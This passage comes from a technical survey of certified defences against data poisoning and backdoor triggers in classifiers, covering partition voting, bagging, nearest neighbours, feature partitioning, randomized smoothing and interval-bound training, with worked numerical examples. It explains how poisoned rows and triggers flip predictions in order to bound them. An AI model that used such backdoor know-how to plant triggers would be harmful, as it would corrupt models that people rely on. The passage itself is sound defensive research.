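DPA assumes that every altered row turns a vote for A into a vote for B. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this assumption less pessimistic. Its method splits the rows into *k* × *d* small parts and gives each part to *d* of *k* × *d* models, so each model still trains on about 1/*k* of the data. An altered row now reaches *d* models, and the defender can check how those models vote. Each one that votes for A can reduce the gap by two, each one that votes for a third label can reduce it by one, and each one that already votes for B cannot reduce it.

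With *k* = 50 and *d* = 16, there are 800 models. If they vote in the same proportions as before, A gets 544 votes and B gets 192, a gap of 352. If all sixteen models that a row reaches vote for A, altering that row can reduce the gap by 32, and eleven such rows close it, as in DPA. But the average row can reduce it by only about 23, so the label would survive fifteen alterations if every row were average. The true certificate lies between eleven and fifteen, because the proof must hold even if the attacker picks the most damaging rows.

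*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the two leading labels, in which each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. This makes use of the models that voted for neither A nor B in the first round. If the four such models in the first example all score A above B, A wins the second round 38 to 12, and flipping thirteen votes only produces a tie.

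The certificate also has to account for other ways to change the prediction. An attacker might push A out of the top two in the first round, or get a third label into the final that does better against A than B would. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the changes needed for each attack and take the smallest.

These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, for different numbers of insertions or deletions. All methods except DPA use *d* = 16. The "boosted" version trains sixteen models with different random seeds on each DPA partition and averages their scores into one vote. An anonymous reviewer suggested this version to Rezaei and colleagues.

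| Method | Models trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 60.55% | 48.85% | 34.61% | 19.90% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 61.71% | 51.18% | 37.12% | 22.08% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |

Finite Aggregation gains at most two and a half points here and needs sixteen times as many models. The run-off needs no extra training, so it can be the better choice. With *k* = 250, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for DPA with a run-off in about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation.

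Rezaei and colleagues also report a much higher certified accuracy of 47.61% at twenty changes, using boosted DPA with a run-off and 32 seeds per part. Their headline gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation comes from this result. The figure looks odd because going from 16 to 32 seeds added twenty points in this setting but less than half a point on GTSRB at the same number of changes. Going from 8 to 16 seeds with *k* = 250 also added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Averaging over more seeds should bring diminishing returns, so some other difference in training may explain the jump. The run-off added at most 3.70 points to boosted DPA on CIFAR-10.

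Better counting may not improve these guarantees much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean rows to learn, the number of poisoned rows that a training set of *N* rows can tolerate is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is right, DPA and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learning method. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples, which fits the large gains in the label-only version of DPA.

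### Random subsamples instead of fixed parts

Bagging is an older way of building a vote. It trains each model on a random subsample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, so a row may appear in many subsamples or in none. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this also gives a certificate. Let *n* be the number of training rows, *m* the number in each subsample, and *p*_A and *p*_B the probabilities that a model trained on a random subsample votes for A or B. If the attacker alters *r* rows in place, then up to small rounding terms the label is safe as long as

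1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*m* < (*p*_A − *p*_B) ÷ 2

The left-hand side is the probability that a subsample contains at least one altered row. The condition is therefore the same as in DPA, but with the share of affected models instead of their number. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 rows are altered and each subsample has 100 rows, about 15% of subsamples contain an altered row, so the label is safe if A leads by more than about 31 percentage points. In this setting, Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1%, which also holds if the attacker inserts or deletes rows.

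An altered row counts only once here, and any training method is allowed, including a randomised one. Without further assumptions about how the models learn, no proof can give a larger certificate from the same probabilities.

Bagging's certificates hold only with high probability, because there are far too many possible subsamples to compute *p*_A and *p*_B exactly. Jia and colleagues instead estimate them by training 1,000 models. With a probability of at least 99.9%, all the certificates for the 10,000 test images are correct. Wang, Levine and Feizi object that a deployed service has no fixed number of inputs, so the chance of at least one wrong certificate keeps growing. They also report that DPA does better on CIFAR-10, with a certified accuracy of over 46% at ten poisoned rows, compared with less than 40% for methods based on random selection. The two threat models differ somewhat,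 though, since bagging counts an altered row as one change and DPA counts it as two.

All these figures are calculated for each test input separately, as if the attacker could poison a different set of rows for every photograph, when a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes how many predictions one poisoned training set can change, by solving an integer optimisation problem. It also proposes replacing the random draws with a hash, which limits how many models any one row can affect. For a single inserted or deleted row, Wang, Levine and Feizi found that considering all test inputs together raised DPA's guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 67.85% to 68.79%, but the difference could be larger for bigger attacks.

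### Nearest neighbours, where the training rows vote

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no separate models. It finds the training images most similar to the input and takes a majority vote of their labels. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same counting argument applies. At worst, an altered row removes one neighbour that votes for A and adds one that votes for B, so the gap again shrinks by at most two. If 34 neighbours vote for A and 12 for B, and ties go to A, the label stays A with up to eleven altered rows. Each altered row counts only once, because the rows themselves are the voters and are not assigned to parts.

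One version of the method uses the *k* nearest rows, and the other uses all rows within a fixed distance. The fixed-distance version can certify several test images jointly. If the images all have different predicted labels, removing a training row can take a supporting vote from only one of them, because the row has only one label. An attacker may therefore be able to change any one of the predictions but not all of them together. Joint certification doesn't work with the *k* nearest rows, because inserting one row pushes another out.

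With 1,000 altered rows on MNIST, the certified accuracy of the fixed-distance version of the nearest-neighbour method was 40.8 points higher than that of DPA and 22.9 points higher than that of bagging. DPA had 2,500 parts and each alteration counted as two changes, so it could not certify anything beyond 624 altered rows. Its certified accuracy at 1,000 must therefore have been zero, which means the nearest-neighbour method reached about 41% and bagging about 18%. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points. The 1,000 altered rows are 1.7% of the training set, which is within the range of injection rates used for CAT.

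The classifier is also interpretable in that a user can look at the training images behind a prediction, but this is less helpful in practice because the experiments with the *k* nearest rows used 5,000 neighbours. With fewer neighbours, accuracy without an attack is higher, but certified accuracy falls faster as the number of altered rows grows.

The result also depends on how the classifier measures similarity. In their main experiments, Jia, Liu and colleagues described the edges in each image with a fixed formula, which an attacker can't poison. Switching to features from CLIP raised the certified accuracy of the *k*-nearest version on CIFAR-10 by 43.0 points at 500 altered rows, but the guarantee then holds only if nobody has tampered with CLIP. A CBM with a learned concept encoder would need a similar assumption, or a separate proof for the encoder.

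### What the vote leaves open

In the notation used earlier, all the methods so far prove that

*F*(*D*′, *z*) = *F*(*D*, *z*)

for some fixed input *z* and every poisoned dataset *D*′ within the budget. Putting the triggered input *x*′ in place of *z* gives *F*(*D*′, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*′), which is stability to the training change.

A defender doesn't need the clean data to check that poisoning hasn't changed a label. The proof works in both directions, so it can start from the votes of the deployed models, even if some of them are poisoned. If the vote gap for an input is large enough, models trained on the clean dataset would have given that input the same label. However, the published accuracies for DPA and its successors were measured on ordinary test images, and the gap may be smaller on an image with a trigger.

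The other equation, *F*(*D*, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*), requires that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Splitting the rows does not ensure this, because every model receives the whole of *x*′. A trigger that looks enough like B could turn a vote of 34 to 12 for A into 34 to 12 for B even if no row is altered. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors on the assumption that the attacker fails when no training data is poisoned.

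This assumption is reasonable for some triggers. Jia, Liu and colleagues put a white square in the bottom right corner of every test image, five pixels wide on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, and the certified accuracies hardly changed. They tested only one trigger per dataset, so this is little evidence about other triggers. The assumption is much less safe for CAT+, whose triggers are already associated with the target class.

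### Splitting features instead of rows

Limiting the trigger as well requires each model to see only part of the input. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) proposes Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which it describes as the transpose of DPA. If the training data is a table with one row per example and one column per feature, DPA splits the rows and FPA splits the columns. Each FPA model trains on every row but only on its own columns, and at test time it sees only those features of the input.

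A trigger that occupies *r* features can then affect at most *r* models across training and testing. A feature that the attacker changes in both the training data and the test input counts only once. With 50 models and a vote of 34 to 12 for A, the predicted label stays A under a trigger of eleven features if ties go to A, even if the attacker has put the trigger into every training row.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee compares a model trained on a feature table *X* and label list *Y* and given input *x* with a model trained on (*X*′, *Y*) and given *x*′. If at most *r* features differ between the two situations, the prediction is the same. This is the full backdoor condition for an attacker who changes features, because it compares the clean corner of the four-way table with the attacked one.

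The experiments use images, in which each pixel is a feature, and two tables of numerical data, Weather and Ames. On Weather, the models predict temperatures, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C. On Ames, they predict house prices, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 15%. The baseline is randomised ablation, which hides most features at random and protects only against changes to the test input.

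| Dataset | Features | Median certificate, FPA | Accuracy at that setting | Median certificate, randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 |

The CIFAR-10 result comes from 115 models, each trained on about nine pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, which helps. Spreading each model's pixels evenly over the image raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points compared with choosing them at random. With 180 models, certified accuracy was 41.6% for changes to any 24 pixels. The two numerical datasets have much smaller certificates, perhaps because a few of their features matter a great deal and each feature can go to only one model.

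The labels are the weak point because every model trains on the whole of *Y*. Changing a single label affects every model's training data, so the number of groups that contain the trigger no longer limits how many models the attack can affect. The main theorem assumes a clean-label attacker, since *Y* is the same on both sides of the comparison, but a supplement to the paper also analyses altered labels.

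If the attacker has changed the labels to *Y*′, the theorem still holds with *Y*′ on both sides:

label from (*X*′, *Y*′) for *x*′ = label from (*X*, *Y*′) for *x*

The reference dataset on the right-hand side now has clean features but the attacker's labels. So the guarantee is only that the trigger does no harm beyond what the wrong labels have already done. To guarantee the clean model's prediction, the defender would also have to prove that replacing *Y* with *Y*′ leaves the prediction unchanged.

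The same difficulty arises with text. TextGuard, a defence for text classifiers, splits words into groups and trains one model on each group, so a three-word trigger can reach at most three models. But if the attacker also relabels the sentences that contain the trigger, the other words in those sentences carry the wrong labels into every group. Counting trigger words can therefore guarantee only that the vote matches that of models trained without the trigger but on the same wrong labels.

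CAT relabels the rows it alters, so any method that splits concepts into groups, as ConceptGuard does, would train every group's model on the false labels. In the earlier example, the birds relabelled as crows would affect even the groups that contain no part of the trigger.

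## How can random noise in the training data give a guarantee?

Voting over separate parts of the data limits the effect of altered rows, but a trigger in the test input still reaches every model. Random noise can limit the effect of both. If a defender adds noise to the training data and to the test input, the noise masks an attacker's small changes, and a label that wins by a large enough margin under the noise must also win without the attack.

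Noise strong enough to hide a trigger also hides what the models need to learn. RAB, an early noise-based certificate, works only for very faint triggers and doesn't cover altered labels. Later methods cover larger attacks, mainly because each of their models trains on a small random sample of the training rows. The most general, from October 2026, can in principle cover altered labels and a trigger together, but its published experiments test the two separately.

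### From a noisy input to a noisy training set

Randomized smoothing began as a defence against changes to the test input. The defender makes many noisy copies of a photograph, classifies each one, and outputs the most common label. The copies form a cloud around the photograph. If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. If 90% of the original copies are labelled "cardinal", a small enough change can't bring that share down to half, so "cardinal" remains the most common label. The argument works for any classifier, because it depends only on the overlap between the clouds and the share of each label.

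Weber and colleagues extended this to training by treating the whole procedure as one function, which takes a dataset and an input and returns a label. The cloud now consists of noisy datasets. A poisoned dataset has a cloud of the same shape with a shifted centre, and the same overlap argument applies. RAB puts this into practice as follows:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image, and leave the labels alone.
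2. Train a model on the noisy images.
3. Repeat both steps with fresh noise. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the large ImageNet collection.
4. Let all the models vote on the input. From the counts, compute a lower limit *p*_A on the probability of the winning label and an upper limit *p*_B on that of the runner-up, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

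The models are trained only on noisy images, so they do badly on clean ones. RAB gives each model a fixed noise pattern, computed from a hash of the model file, and adds it to every test input. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy for very small changes from around 20% to around 80%. Since the pattern never varies, it counts as part of the model and gives no protection against a trigger in the input.

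### How faint a trigger has to be

Write δᵢ for the change to training image *i*, and ‖δᵢ‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. RAB guarantees that the changes to the training images make no difference to the label if

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where *r* is the number of altered rows and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. DPA, the partition vote described earlier, lets the attacker do anything to a few rows. RAB lets the attacker change every row, as long as the changes are small in total.

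Suppose σ is 0.2, the value for CIFAR-10, and the limits on the two probabilities are 90% and 10%. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 2.56, or about 0.256. If the attacker adds the same trigger to *r* images, the guarantee holds when the trigger's length is less than 0.256/√*r*. For a trigger of length 0.1, the size in the RAB experiments, the guarantee therefore covers up to six images. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the lower limit on *p*_A at 99.9% confidence is only about 99.3%, which is enough for 24 images.

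These triggers are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger of length 0.1 could change one value by a tenth of its range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a 1% change to all of them has a length of 0.55, which is more than the bound allows for a single image even after a unanimous vote. The five-pixel-wide white square from the nearest-neighbour experiments on MNIST has a length of 5 on a black background. At RAB's MNIST setting of σ = 0.5, the bound allows only about 1.2 when 1,000 models vote unanimously.

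The trigger size covered by the guarantee also shrinks as the number of altered images grows. At an injection rate of 1% on the full CIFAR-10 training set, the attacker alters 500 images, and the bound of 0.256 allows a trigger of only about 0.011 in each. Weber and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning pretrained models on 0.1% of the data, which is 50 images for CIFAR-10 and 60 for MNIST. Six altered images are then 12% of the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning set, but the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

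Here are the results for a one-pixel trigger. The last three columns include only triggered images that fooled an ordinary model, so an ordinary model would score 0% there. Activation clustering is an empirical defence that uses a model's internal values to look for unusual training rows.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Accuracy under attack, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB | Accuracy under attack, activation clustering |
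|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% |

With a trigger spread faintly over the whole image, certified accuracy on ImageNette fell to 9.2%. These were good results for a method with no other certified defence to compare against, and RAB only slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. RAB's certified accuracies can't be compared directly with DPA's, which cover all test images and not just those whose predictions an attack had already flipped.

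Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't need a thousand training runs. With Gaussian noise, there is an exact formula for the probability that a noisy training example lands at a given distance from the input. Weber and colleagues rounded the distances to 200 levels, then updated the probability of each possible count of closer neighbours per class, one training example at a time. This gives the exact probability that each label wins among the three nearest neighbours, and takes about 2.5 seconds per input. The stated bound on the running time grows exponentially with the number of classes, which matters little for spam detection but could matter for classifying 200 bird species.

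On Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails with 57 features each, the exact version had a certified accuracy of 33.3% to 41.7%, depending on the trigger. On images, its certified accuracy was below 2%, because comparing raw pixels classifies photographs poorly. Even without a trigger, the nearest-neighbour classifier classified only 18.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

RAB's guarantee also does not cover changes to the labels. It compares a model trained on the poisoned images with one trained on clean images *and the attacker's labels*. Weber and colleagues state that flipping labels can still damage the model. The CAT attack on CBMs changes no pixels, so every δᵢ is zero and RAB's condition holds for any label that wins the vote, however narrowly. The certificate would then guarantee only that the model behaves like one trained on the same false concepts and labels.

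### Removing the noise before training

Noisy images are hard to learn from, but a defender can clean them up before training. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) adds noise to the training images, then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise removes the attacker's faint changes, and the diffusion model restores most of the picture. The guarantee still holds because the overlap argument allows any processing after the noise is added.

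Hong and colleagues consider a clean-label attacker who makes imperceptible changes to some training images so that the model misclassifies one particular input. To certify predictions, they trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, each on a differently noised and denoised copy of the data. Training took 15 seconds per model on one graphics card, for a total of 1.7 days. Accuracy without an attack ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

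The method greatly reduced the success of actual attacks. In a test where the victim fine-tunes a pretrained model that the attacker also has, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 100% of the time without the defence. The lowest level of noise reduced this to 4% or 0%, depending on which measure of change the attack used, and the model lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. For models trained from scratch, the defence reduced attack success rates to between 2% and 16%.

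Hong and colleagues found that even a single training run can be enough to stop these attacks in practice. This is evidence for an empirical defence only, because a single run has no vote on which to base a certificate. The evidence is also limited to altered images, since denoising does not correct false labels or false concept annotations.

### Flipping values at random

Gaussian noise suits pixels, but a concept annotation is a row of zeros and ones, so the natural way to add noise is to flip some of the values. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines this with bagging. For each model, it draws a small sample of training rows and gives each feature and label in the sample a fixed chance of being replaced by a random value. It also flips features of the test input.

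The proof starts by counting the values that differ between the clean and the attacked data. Suppose a concept trigger overwrites two values in the test input, and the attacker alters 1% of the training rows, changing two concepts and the label in each. A sample of 30 rows has a 74% chance of containing no altered row, so that only the two values in the test input differ. There is a 22% chance of one altered row, which makes five differences, and a 4% chance of two or more. Plain bagging assumes that one altered row in the sample is enough to ruin the model, whereas BagFlip accounts for the possibility that the random flips may mask the five differences.

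The protection from a given flip rate is easiest to calculate for the trigger alone. Suppose the defender flips each concept with 20% probability and the trigger changes one concept. The value set by the trigger then appears in 80% of the noisy copies of the triggered input and 20% of the noisy copies of the clean one, so the trigger can make any outcome at most four times as likely. If the losing labels together get less than 12.5% of the vote on the clean input, the trigger can't raise their share to 50%, so the winning label still wins.

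The same reasoning gives the share of votes that the winning label needs for larger triggers, if the training sample contains no altered rows:

| Concepts changed by the trigger | Votes needed, 20% of concepts flipped | Votes needed, 40% of concepts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 80.4% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 89.3% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 96.2% |

Even if all 1,000 models vote for the same class, the defender can only conclude that its true share of the vote is at least about 99.3%. At a flip rate of 20%, that is enough to certify triggers of at most about four concepts. At 40%, the defender could in theory certify the twenty-concept triggers of the CAT experiments, but about 46 of a bird's 116 concepts would be wrong in every vector, and the right species would still have to win 96% of the votes.

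A more basic problem for CAT on bird photographs is that BagFlip can't cover an attacker who relabels birds. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, point out that BagFlip treats the label as one more feature. It can certify against attacks on labels only if features and labels have the same number of possible values and the same flip rate. Concepts have two possible values, but CUB has 200 species. BagFlip could cover relabelling in a task with two classes.

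BagFlip's certificates are also slightly conservative. Rose and Oprea show that its proof holds even for a learner that is given the list of sampled rows. Real learners don't use this information, so they may be safer than the certificate guarantees.

### Separate limits for rows, features, labels and triggers

Rose and Oprea propose a framework that removes this restriction and includes RAB, bagging and BagFlip as special cases. Its threat model has four limits:

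- the number of training rows that the attacker may alter
- the size of the change to the features of each altered row
- the size of the change to its label
- the size of the change to the test input

The attacker may replace rows but not insert or delete any. A certified prediction stays the same under every attack within the four limits, including attacks that use false labels. This is the full backdoor condition for clean and attacked data.

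The defender draws a random sample of rows for each model and adds noise to the features, the labels and the test input. The type of noise can differ between them. One theorem combines Gaussian noise for continuous features with random flips for discrete ones, which would fit a CBM's training rows of pixels, concepts and labels.

Earlier proofs needed a new derivation for each combination of noise and attacker. Rose and Oprea instead use *f*-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The most familiar member is total variation, the largest difference that the attack can make to the probability of any event. If it is at most τ, the winning label can lose at most τ and the runner-up can gain at most τ, so the label is safe when it leads by more than 2τ. The hockey-stick divergences generalise this. For a chosen number β of at least 1, they measure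 the largest possible value of

probability of an event under attack − β × its probability without the attack.

Taken together over all values of β, exact hockey-stick divergences give the best certificate that anyone can prove from the vote shares alone.

To compute a divergence, the defender has to consider all *n*^*k* ways to draw *k* rows from *n* with replacement. Rose and Oprea group these samples by how many altered rows they contain. The noise has to mask the same number of altered rows in every sample in a group, so one calculation per group is enough. They then average the results, weighted by each group's probability. This gives an upper limit on the true divergence, so the certificate is valid but may be smaller than the true divergence would allow.

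The sampling explains most of the improvement over RAB. MNIST-17, the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, has 13,007 training images, so an attacker who alters 2% of them changes about 260. If each change has a length of 1, as does the trigger in the test input, their combined length is √261, or about 16. With noise of σ = 1, certifying that would require a vote share too high to prove with any realistic number of models. A random sample of 100 images contains only about two altered ones, so the combined length is about √3, or 1.7. If every sample had exactly two, a vote share of about 96% would be enough.

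Against clean-label backdoors on MNIST-17, the new method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the rows altered, while RAB could certify essentially nothing once more than 0.5% were altered. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task.

However, the advantage of assuming small changes disappears quickly as the allowed change grows. On MNIST without a trigger in the test input, limiting the change to each row to a length of 1 gave much larger certificates than plain bagging, which has no such limit. At a length of 2, equivalent to turning four black pixels white, the certificates were almost the same as for plain bagging.

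Labels are even harder to randomise without losing a lot of information, because a training row has only one label, while an image has hundreds of pixels that repeat much of the same information. In the experiments on altered features and labels, the defender kept 90% of the labels and randomised the rest. This improved on plain bagging only for the two tasks with two classes. On MNIST-17, the certificates covered attacks that altered up to 3.5% of the training rows. The two ten-class tasks showed no gain, which is discouraging for a CBM that has to distinguish 200 species.

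The experiments test altered labels and triggers in the test input only separately. CAT needs both, so there is no measured certificate for an attack of its kind, although the mathematics allows one. Rose and Oprea themselves name three other limits. The method needs thousands of models, it doesn't use any special properties of the data or the learning method, and nobody yet understands well how to balance smaller samples against stronger noise.

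### Combining fixed parts with a noisy input

A cheaper design leaves the training data free of noise. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) combined DPA's fixed parts with noise on the test input, and Rose and Oprea derive the same result in their framework. If the attacker alters rows in at most *r* of *N* parts, and the trigger can change the probability of any event under the input noise by at most τ, then the whole attack can change it by at most

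*r*/*N* + (1 − *r*/*N*) × τ.

The first term counts an altered part as completely lost, so the attacker may write anything into its rows, including false labels and concepts. The second term accounts for the trigger's effect on the remaining models. This closes the gap left by row voting, as long as the trigger is small compared with the noise.

In the earlier example of 50 models, 34 vote for A and 12 for B. If these are the average votes under the input noise, A leads by 44 percentage points. If the trigger is half as long as the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, τ is about 0.197. An attack that alters one part can then change any probability by at most 0.213, so A needs a lead of 42.7 points and is safe. If the attack alters two parts, A needs a lead of 45.9 points and is no longer safe. Without a trigger, the same vote was safe against changes to eleven parts. The hockey-stick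 divergences may give a somewhat better result than this simple calculation.

The defender trains each model once and can reuse it for any number of inputs, which takes far less computation than retraining thousands of models on noisy samples. But models trained only on clean inputs may perform poorly on noisy ones, which would shrink the lead that the certificate depends on.

### Proving that a detector will find the backdoor

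*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, NeurIPS 2023) offers a guarantee about detecting backdoored classifiers rather than about their predictions. It tests a trained classifier by adding noise to one clean image from each class and averaging the resulting label probabilities. Because the images come from different classes, no single label should dominate the average. In a backdoored classifier, noise tends to push images of all classes towards the target class, so that class's average probability is unusually high. CBD compares this value with those from a set of classifiers known to be clean.

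The comparison gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate, the share of clean classifiers that CBD wrongly flags. This limit is probabilistic because it depends on which clean classifiers the defender happens to use for comparison. It also holds only if those classifiers behave like the clean ones that CBD later inspects.

Detection is guaranteed if the trigger is small enough and keeps working when noise is added to the image. Xiang and colleagues tested random-pattern triggers with a length of at most 0.75 and an attack success rate above 90%:

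| Dataset | Backdoored models detected | Detection guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% |

A defender who finds a backdoor this way still has to repair or replace the model, since CBD doesn't prove that any particular prediction is right. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by choosing a larger trigger or one that noise easily disrupts. CAT plants no pattern in the images, so the noise would have to perturb a CBM's concept vector to reveal a concept trigger.

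## Can the training process be bounded directly, as for decision trees and linear models?

Voting and random noise treat training as a black box, and their proofs hold whatever the models learn. A defender can instead analyse the training process and compute a set that contains every model an attacker could cause it to produce. If every model in the set gives an input the same label, that label is certified. The set may also contain models that no attack could produce, which can weaken the certificate but not invalidate it.

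The effects of a few altered training rows are fairly easy to calculate for decision trees and linear classifiers. They are much harder to calculate for neural networks, because the set of parameters that the altered rows could produce grows with every training step. Published guarantees for neural networks mostly cover tiny changes, short training runs or infinitely wide networks. In a CBM, the concept encoder is a deep network, but the label head may be a single linear layer.

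### Every tree an attacker could cause

A decision tree sorts inputs by asking questions about them. At each point, training picks the question that best separates the labels. Suppose a tree may ask only one question about 100 photographs, and the best one is "red wings?":

| | Cardinals | Crows |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 48 | 2 |
| No red wings | 5 | 45 |

The tree gives each group its majority label, so it makes seven errors. Suppose the next-best question, "short beak?", would make 20, and an attacker can rewrite any three rows. Each rewritten row changes a question's error count by at most one, so the counts can get no closer than 10 and 17, and the tree still splits on red wings. At worst, the majority among red-winged birds shrinks from 48–2 to 45–5, so every tree the attacker could produce still labels a red-winged bird a cardinal.

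If "short beak?" made only 12 errors, the attacker might be able to make it the better question, with nine errors to the other question's ten. The certifier would then have to keep both trees, and could certify only the birds that both are sure to label the same way. In a deeper tree this can happen at every question, so the set of possible trees can grow quickly.

Drews and colleagues (2020) and Meyer and colleagues (2021) certify decision trees by abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. The overview of certificates in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) lists both methods as covering poisoning by inserted and deleted training rows. Neither covers a trigger in the test input, such as one that removes "red wings" from a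 cardinal. A certifier could allow for such a trigger by following both branches at every split where it might have changed the outcome.

The same overview lists a certificate for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weighs each feature separately. It covers altered features in the training data but neither altered labels nor triggers. As described earlier, nearest-neighbour classifiers also have certificates. Lai and colleagues' claim that provable defences are missing is therefore true of CBMs but not of interpretable models in general. Several simple ones already have poisoning certificates, though most of these do not cover triggers.

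### Linear models and altered labels

Some linear classifiers allow an exact count of the label changes that a prediction survives. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, and fit the classifier by least squares, the method of ordinary linear regression. Its score for an input is then a weighted sum of the training labels,

score = *a*₁*y*₁ + *a*₂*y*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*y*ₙ

and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. The weights *a*ᵢ depend on the training features and on the input, but not on the labels. An attacker who can change only labels can therefore do nothing except reverse the sign of some terms.

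Suppose five training rows have the terms 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to a score of 1.3. Flipping the first label lowers the score by 1.0, to 0.3. Flipping the second as well lowers it to −0.5, which changes the prediction. No other choice of one or two labels lowers the score further, because these are the largest terms. The prediction is therefore safe against one altered label but not two.

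Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) instead certified linear classifiers against altered labels by randomly flipping labels before the least-squares fit. Their guarantee covers only poisoning. Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) had earlier derived an upper bound on the total test error of a poisoned linear model, but this bound doesn't show whether a particular prediction is safe.

Altered features are harder to handle than altered labels, because they change the weights *a*ᵢ themselves.

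### Following one parameter through training

A neural network has no such formula. Training starts from initial parameters and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that reduces the error. The certifier can follow this process by replacing each parameter with an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value. After every step, it calculates how far the attacker could have moved both ends.

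Take a model with a single parameter *w*, which it outputs for every input. It has ten training rows, eight with the label 1 and two with the label 0, so the average label is 0.8. Training with squared error and a learning rate of 0.5 repeats the update

*w* ← *w* − 0.5 × (*w* − average label)

starting from *w* = 0. The attacker may change one label, which puts the average anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

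In the first step, the bracket lies between −0.9 and −0.7, so *w* ends up between 0.35 and 0.45. In the second step, the bracket can be as low as 0.35 − 0.9 = −0.55 and as high as 0.45 − 0.7 = −0.25. To be safe, the certifier combines the lowest *w* with the highest bracket, and the highest *w* with the lowest bracket:

| | Clean training | What the attacker can really reach | Interval that the certifier computes |
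|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| After step 2 | 0.60 | 0.525 to 0.675 | 0.475 to 0.725 |

After the second step, the computed interval is too wide because the attacker cannot reach its ends. Reaching 0.475 would require *w* to be 0.35 in one part of the formula and 0.45 in another. The error compounds with each step, and after ten steps the computed interval is about 11.3 wide, while the range the attacker can reach is just under 0.2 wide.

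*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) shows that this widening is unavoidable with intervals. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so each training step widens the parameter's interval by the learning rate times the width of the gradient's interval (the bracket in the example). In a simplified case, the paper also finds that training starts to diverge once the parameter's interval contains the best value. It concludes that a certifier should use as few training steps as possible.

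After training, the certifier computes the range of each label's score over all the parameters in the intervals. The prediction is safe if one label's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. To cover triggers, the certifier also lets the test input vary within an interval. The check then covers the full backdoor condition for any trigger within that interval.

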